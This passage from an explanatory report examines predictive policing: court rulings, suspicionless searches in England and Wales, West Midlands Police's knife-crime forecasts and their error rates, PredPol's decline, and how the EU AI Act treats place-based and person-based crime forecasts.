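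Judge Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, called the ruling a "gut-punch to predictive policing", according to the ABA Journal's *4th Circuit spars over predictive policing*. He worried that police could no longer respond to crime as efficiently as data allowed. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Bashes Predictive Policing*, which is hostile to Wilkinson, quotes him as arguing that communities deserve the chance to try predictive policing and that local governments, many of them "majority-minority", have some latitude in choosing their strategies. The dissenters also feared that police would abandon poorer, high-crime areas. Judge Julius Richardson, writing for all six dissenters, argued that the officers had responded reasonably to an emergency.

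Several judges in the majority wrote separately to answer Wilkinson. Chief Judge Roger Gregory dismissed his opinion as lacking legal reasoning, and Judge Stephanie Thacker used the phrase "racial profiling writ large". The University of Cincinnati Law Review's *Predictive Policing Technology* (2021) summarises their worry that relying on such forecasts could weaken the rights of people in high-crime areas and perpetuate racial bias.

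The dissenters' strongest argument was based on the gunfire. If one of the five to eight men was the shooter, each had a 12% to 20% chance of being him, which is at least as high as the find rate for weapon searches in England and Wales. But that figure comes entirely from the shots fired half a minute earlier. The three months of violence explain why the officers were nearby, but they are no reason to suspect Curry more than anyone else in the field.

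The police had in effect made a place-based forecast by hand, and it proved right, but the stop was still unlawful. The ruling still lets departments post officers where they expect violence, so it is less damaging to forecasting than Wilkinson suggested. The court also didn't evaluate an algorithm, since the officers were assigned based on recent shootings and killings, and the judges' remarks about predictive policing were not part of the court's decision.

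### Searches without suspicion in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales normally need reasonable grounds to suspect that the person they search is carrying something such as drugs, a weapon or stolen goods. The main exception is section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, which allows officers to search anyone in a specified area for weapons, for a limited time, when police anticipate violence there.

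The government made this power easier to use in a pilot that began in 2019 and became permanent policy in 2021. It lowered the rank needed for an authorisation to inspector, and the officer now has to believe only that serious violence *may* happen, not that it *will*. An authorisation can last 24 hours, and a superintendent can extend it by another 24. The government also dropped the expectation that forces would tell residents in advance where practicable.

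Police made 5,572 section 60 searches in the year to March 2025, 5.4% more than the year before. Only 21 of the 44 forces made any. Merseyside's total rose from 652 to 1,810 after the Southport stabbings of July 2024. As this suggests, forces usually designate an area for these searches in response to a major incident or specific intelligence.

The rules around searches were still changing in 2026. New Law Journal's *Stop and search by the numbers* (2026) reports political calls to expand section 60, alongside evidence that the tactic works best when tightly targeted. Police Professional's *College of Policing launches consultation to strengthen national stop and search standards* reports that the College, which sets professional standards, has consulted on stricter guidance, partly in response to a formal complaint about section 60. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a briefing by the law firm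 DWF, lists new powers, including one to enter premises without a warrant when a signal such as GPS has located stolen goods there and the matter is urgent. A GPS signal is far more specific than a neighbourhood forecast because it points to a building.

A monthly or yearly forecast is poorly suited to a 48-hour power. The 41 London areas averaged about 7.6 non-fatal stabbings a year each, so the chance of one in any 48 hours was about 4%. The chance of a killing was less than 0.1%. Even in a neighbourhood with a 60% chance of a homicide next month, the chance over two days is only about 6%. An inspector could argue that 4% is enough to say that violence "may" happen. But the same argument would apply all year, and police would need about 180 consecutive authorisations to act on it, making a temporary power permanent.

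Massey et al. suggest a use closer to the purpose of section 60. A computer would update the risk continually, and police could declare an area high-risk for a short time after several stabbings in quick succession. They propose that the published calculation could support a "special authorization" for searches in that area alone, after substantial discussion with residents. Residents could examine the calculation, which they can rarely do with secret intelligence.

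The paper mentions a 10% chance of a homicide as a possible threshold. To reach that during a one-week authorisation, the risk would have to be more than 30 times the usual weekly level in London's most dangerous areas. The paper's data can't show whether a cluster of stabbings raises the risk that far, because the study counted stabbings by year and did not measure the time between a stabbing and the next killing.

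## Who uses such forecasts now, and under what rules?

The system in use that most resembles the Belém model is in England. West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the towns around it, forecasts where people will be stabbed over the next four weeks and uses the forecasts to help decide where to send a special team of officers. It forecasts stabbings rather than killings, which are much rarer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the force recorded 706 serious knife assaults on people under 25 and 18 knife killings in the same age group.

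The Belém model appears to have remained a research result. There is no public record of police in Belém or any other Brazilian city using this kind of homicide forecast, though a force may have done so without announcing it. Police in Belém would have to retrain the model before using it, because killings there have fallen so much since 2018.

### From a forecast to a patrol plan

West Midlands Police's *Evaluation of the predictive tools for short term forecasting of Knife Crime* (2023) describes software that divides the force's area into one-kilometre squares and predicts the number of stabbings in each. The software uses two years of records and the trend over 20 years, and it updates the forecast every week.

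The forecast goes to the intelligence analysts of Project Guardian, a Home Office-funded programme against serious youth violence. They look for neighbourhoods with two or more predicted stabbings, then check these against the same period the previous year, recent intelligence reports and what local officers know about gang tensions. Each month they recommend a location to a board chaired by an assistant chief constable, and the board decides which area, smaller than a ward, Guardian's taskforce of 26 officers will patrol. In early 2023 only 13 people could open the forecast, so that nobody would send officers anywhere based on the software alone.

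Officers then patrol on foot or in plain clothes, set up metal-detecting arches, search parks and drains for hidden weapons, and refer vulnerable young people to support services. They also stop and search people at their own discretion. In four weeks in late 2022 the taskforce made 72 searches and 27 arrests, recovered 15 weapons and made 12 referrals. At most about one search in five found a weapon, and the true share was probably lower because some of the weapons were likely found in parks and drains.

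The force illustrates the forecast's value with a decision from December 2022. The taskforce had spent most of the year in the west of Birmingham, where youth violence had fallen, and the software predicted that the violence would stay under control. There had just been six knife offences in a fortnight in Walsall, a nearby town, so the board moved the whole team there. While the team was away, the west of Birmingham had a murder and six other knife incidents. Police authorised section 60 searches there for two days and brought the taskforce back for the same period.

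One episode can't show whether the forecast was good, and officers did recover weapons and make arrests in Walsall. But the episode reflects poorly on a forecast of calm. The taskforce's patrols may have kept western Birmingham quiet.

West Midlands Police stopped regular use of a similar forecasting tool for all serious violence when it narrowed its priority to knife attacks on young people. The force also wanted forecasts one to five years ahead for funding decisions. Its *Long-term forecasting of Knife Crime (Used causing Injury)* (2022) concluded that a simple model worked best for these.

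The College of Policing's *Knife crime prediction model* (2024), an entry in the professional body's register of police practices, lists the four-week forecast as in use from April 2024. In December 2025, answering a request for information, West Midlands Police named it as one of four machine-learning models then in use. By then the forecast gave each square a category of relative likelihood.

### What a false alarm costs

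During the trial period the forecast had an average sensitivity of 17% and a precision of 36%, and it left unflagged 97% of the squares without a stabbing. These figures are consistent with about 9% of squares having a stabbing in any four weeks. The table applies them to 1,000 squares.

| | Stabbing happened | No stabbing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 883 | 958 |
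| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The model misses five of every six squares where someone is stabbed. The force accepts this because it designed the model to avoid wasting officers' time. A flagged square is about four times as likely as an average one to have a stabbing, and a force with one taskforce can't visit 90 squares anyway.

The force compares the model with the hot spot map it would otherwise use. The model's precision was about 47% higher, which puts the map's at around 24%. The map covered far more of the stabbings but sent officers to many more places where nothing happened.

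The force also puts a price on patrolling the wrong places, which the College of Policing's entry describes as part of judging whether the model is worth the money. To take invented figures, suppose the map flags 200 squares, 49 of which have a stabbing, and patrolling a square for four weeks costs £1,000.

| | Squares patrolled | Cost | Squares reached that had a stabbing | Cost per square reached |
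|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 42 | £42,000 | 15 | £2,800 |
| Hot spot map | 200 | £200,000 | 49 | £4,100 |

The model costs less per stabbing location reached, but the map reaches 34 more locations for an extra £158,000, or about £4,600 each, which a city might think worth paying. Comparing the two requires a value for a stabbing that police might have prevented as well as a cost for a wasted patrol. A force that counts only wasted patrols will always prefer the tool that flags fewer places.

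The comparison also favours the model because it flags fewer squares. A map cut down to its 42 worst squares would almost certainly be more precise than a map with 200, but the force's evaluation doesn't report that map's precision, so nobody can tell how much of the 47% comes from better forecasting and how much from flagging fewer squares.

The force's other headline figure is that the model's error was 18% lower than the map's. It calculated the error by adding up the gaps between forecast and actual stabbings in every square and dividing by the total number of stabbings. For rare events, a model can lower this error just by predicting fewer stabbings. If ten squares each have a 20% chance of one stabbing, two of them will have one in a typical period. A forecast of zero everywhere is then wrong by 2 in total, an error of 100%. A forecast of 0.2 everywhere is exactly right on average,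 but it is wrong by 0.8 in two squares and 0.2 in eight, or 3.2 in total, an error of 160%.

According to the College of Policing's entry, updated in September 2025, the model is now 38% more accurate than the hot spot approach, but the entry does not define accuracy. It also classes the evidence for the practice as "untested", which is fair, since no one has compared stabbings in areas police patrolled because of the forecast with stabbings in areas they chose from a map. The force started a randomised trial of Guardian patrols, but this tests patrols in hot spots rather than the software that might pick them.

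Project Guardian's best-known result, a 16% fall in knife crime over 12 months, has little to do with the forecast. Police Professional's *West Midlands Police reduces knife crime by 16%* reports the fall, along with 812 arrests and more than 500 seized weapons. In *Data-driven policing*, Askew and Starmer, two members of the force, credit the mapping of past crime. Cities Today's *West Midlands cuts knife crime with data* adds that analysts used records from 2021 to 2024 to find risky places such as transport interchanges and fast-food outlets. Some of the fall would probably have happened without the project, because knife crime has been falling across the country.

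### What the ethics committee asked

Few police forces would have published figures like these. West Midlands Police did so because the force and its Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees it, have a committee of outside experts that reviews new data tools. The committee's role is advisory, according to *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a study of its influence based on 26 interviews. The commissioner publishes the committee's papers and minutes.

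The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) contains the minutes of the committee's first detailed discussion of the knife-crime model. Members asked whether the forecast would show anything police didn't already know, and one suspected that the hot spots were already known. The force's analyst conceded that the main hot spots had been in and around city centres for 20 years, but said the model would be most useful for finding less obvious places. The member who doubted its novelty also worried that it could stigmatise communities and create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The committee voted unanimously to ask for more information, mainly about bias in the data and whether the forecasts would lead to aggressive policing.

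At the same meeting, the force's analysts reported that they had abandoned another project, an attempt to predict violence from intelligence reports of community tension, after finding no usable link. The committee commended them for stopping. The committee's most useful effect is probably to give analysts a reason to admit when a forecast doesn't work, because they have to present their results to outsiders.

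The committee returned to the knife-crime model several times. By February 2023 it was asking whether the forecast influenced section 60 searches, according to the minutes in West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Data Ethics Committee* (2023). It was told that the forecast was one of several sources behind decisions on deployment and on section 60 orders. So a forecast about a place can already contribute to a decision that lets police search anyone in an area without suspicion, though in this force an assistant chief constable had to approve such orders, while most forces leave that to an inspector.

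The committee advised the force to proceed and to return within six months. Its members were reassured that the tool was better than hot spot analysis, but they did not ask for a comparison in which both methods flagged the same number of squares. According to the College of Policing, the process did not change the modelling. It may still have affected how officers use the model, since the committee had pressed for an explanation of how the forecasts would fit into decisions.

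### The national crime map

In August 2025 the UK government announced a crime map covering England and Wales. It allocated £4 million for prototypes due by April 2026, with a working system due by 2030. Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition announces predictive policing prototype* lists the planned data as police, council and social services records, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders.

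As of late 2026, the knife-crime map in use in England and Wales shows only past offences. The UK government's April 2026 plan to halve knife crime describes the map, which divides the two countries into 1.46 million hexagons, each about the size of ten football pitches. The Home Office has shared it with the 27 police forces whose areas have 90% of knife crime, along with a £26 million fund for patrols, cameras and local projects. In Brixton, in south London, the map highlighted two hexagons. Police and the council traced much of the violence there to phone robberies, and responded with youth workers, better cameras, more neighbourhood policing and changes to the places where people hid knives.

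The government emphasises that all the knife crime recorded in a year happened in under 2.5% of the hexagons. Like the 1.4% figure for areas in London, this is less impressive than it sounds, because the roughly 50,000 knife offences that police in England and Wales record each year would fall in only about 3.4% of the hexagons even if they were spread at random. A commander needs to know whether the same hexagons are dangerous again the following year.

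The predictive version is still in development. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), the public research funder UKRI launched a second phase in April to produce an "AI-powered national crime map" covering knife crime, theft and violence against women and girls. The government has provisionally allocated £15 million over three years. In July 2026, UKRI's *Safer Streets mission* still gave 2030 as the date for an integrated national map, with local pilots meant to cut the crimes they target by 30%. The Home Office's *'No Place for Knives' campaign launches in London hotspots* (2026), a press release from November, promotes patrols, metal detection and facial recognition in Westminster and Croydon but does not mention forecasts.

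That leaves time to design a proper test, in which some pilot areas would get the new forecasts and others would keep the map of past offences. Meeting a target of a 30% fall wouldn't by itself show whether prediction adds anything.

### Why PredPol lost its customers

PredPol, the best-known place-based software in the United States, has disappeared. It grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and a university researcher, and in 2019 the company counted 60 police departments as customers, most with 100 to 200 officers.

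Some police departments stopped using the software because of its cost. Mountain View, California, spent more than $60,000 on it between 2013 and 2018, and Hagerstown, Maryland, paid $15,000 a year until 2018. These are small sums for a police department, so the cancellations suggest that commanders saw little benefit. In Los Angeles, an internal audit in 2019 found too little data to tell whether the software had reduced crime, and the department ended the programme in April 2020.

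In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo reported that PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, made most of its forecasts for Black and Latino neighbourhoods and few for wealthier white ones. In 2023 The Markup checked the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than one in 200 had come true.

That figure also has to be compared with chance. Each prediction named one small box and one shift, so it was very unlikely to be right. If a town has 600 such boxes and one relevant crime per shift, a box picked at random would be right about once in 600 tries. Software that was right once in 200 tries would be three times as good as guessing, but it would still be nearly useless to an officer, who would have to visit about 200 boxes to be in the right one once.

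SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers in 2023, and Geolitica was due to close at the end of that year. So the software declined more because of money, weak evidence and bad publicity than because of the law.

A few cities have passed laws restricting predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, suspended it in 2017 and banned it in 2020. New Orleans restricted it later in 2020 but loosened its surveillance ordinance in 2022, and Oakland banned it in early 2021. Such bans do not cover hot spot policing. Departments can still send officers to the places with the most recorded violence, and those records have the same faults as the data used in forecasts.

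### The EU's line between people and places

The European Union's AI Act treats forecasts about people much more strictly than forecasts about places. Article 5 bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or judging their personality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this does not ban crime forecasting in general. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Forum found that no authority had announced any action under it.

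*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, list place-based crime predictions as outside the Act's ban. The guidelines are not binding. *EU AI Act unpacked #25*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, notes an exception to this exclusion where the system uses location data to profile a person. Another firm, Stevens & Bolton, notes that the guidelines count a person's place of residence among the characteristics the ban covers.

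If software gives a district a 10% chance of a killing next month, police can send patrols or outreach workers there, and this falls well outside the Article 5 ban. If the software gives each resident a score based on address, age and nationality, that is profiling and the ban applies. Adding a token input doesn't avoid the ban, because any additional factor has to be real, substantial and meaningful. A system that helps an officer assess someone on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime is allowed.

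An officer who stops a man because he lives in the flagged district is making the same inference as the banned software, but making it himself. The Act regulates AI systems and how people use them, so it is unclear whether it covers that stop. The ordinary law on searches protects the resident better.

Systems that the ban does not cover may still be "high-risk", which means they must meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes estimating whether a person will become a victim, or whether a person will offend if the estimate uses more than profiling. These entries concern people, so a tool that only ranks neighbourhoods should normally fall outside the list. It would be included if police intended to use it to choose which residents to visit. One entry also covers the past criminal behaviour of groups, which could include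 a map of gang activity.

Whether the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends on the purpose its developer intends, not on its technology, according to GeoAI and the Law Newsletter. The law requires human involvement, but this doesn't take a system off the high-risk list, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains. A filter exempts some listed systems, but not those that profile people, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. These readings could change, because the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May as a consultation text.

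None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 August 2030 as the final date for systems meant for public authorities.

### Forecasting which people will kill

Britain is outside the EU, and its government has studied the kind of forecast that the Act treats most strictly. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice had been working on what it first called a "homicide prediction project". It aimed to see whether police and probation data could improve estimates of which offenders would go on to kill. The ministry described it as research only, using data on people with convictions. Statewatch argued from the documents that the data would also cover victims and people never convicted,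 which the ministry denied.

Killers are so rare in any such group that most flags will be wrong. Suppose the data cover 500,000 people, of whom 200 will kill someone within the year. A model that flags half of the killers and only 1% of everyone else would be better than most published forecasts. It would flag 100 future killers and about 5,000 people who will not kill anyone, a precision of 2%. London's top areas had a precision of 15%, and the residents of a wrongly flagged area got some extra patrols. A named person who is wrongly flagged could face stricter supervision or a longer wait for release.

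West Midlands Police already make forecasts about individuals too. They estimate the probability that people who have stalked or harassed someone will commit a high-harm crime, and run a similar model for victims. UKRI wants tools by 2030 that identify individuals at risk of being drawn into knife crime, whether as attackers or victims. Amnesty International has called for a ban on AI risk-profiling systems, arguing that they are discriminatory and can produce misleading results that violate human rights law (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026).

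### What police have to publish

To judge a forecast, a resident would need its error rates, a comparison with a simple baseline, the number of searches and arrests that followed, and an evaluation by someone other than the police or the seller. No set of rules described here requires all four. The table compares the EU's rules and those in England and Wales with what the West Midlands has chosen to publish.

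| | EU, forecast of places only | EU, high-risk system (from December 2027) | England and Wales | West Midlands, by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Not required | Developer must give them to the police, not the public | Not required | Published in 2023 |
| Comparison with a baseline | Not required | Not required | Not required | Published, but with unequal numbers of flags |
| Searches and arrests after a forecast | Not required | Not required | Only force-wide totals | Published for one four-week period |
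| Independent evaluation | Not required | Developer can usually assess itself | Not required | Outside committee, but no independent test |

The EU also requires high-risk police systems to be registered, but in a section of the register that the public can't see. American cities vary too much to fit in one column, and those that ban the tools have nothing to publish.

*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the British civil liberties group Liberty, calls for compulsory independent testing, a named person accountable for each decision and a regulator able to enforce the rules. Those demands would fill most of the gaps in the British column. They do not include comparing forecasts with a map of past crime, and a forecast could pass an independent accuracy test without giving police any information beyond what the map shows.
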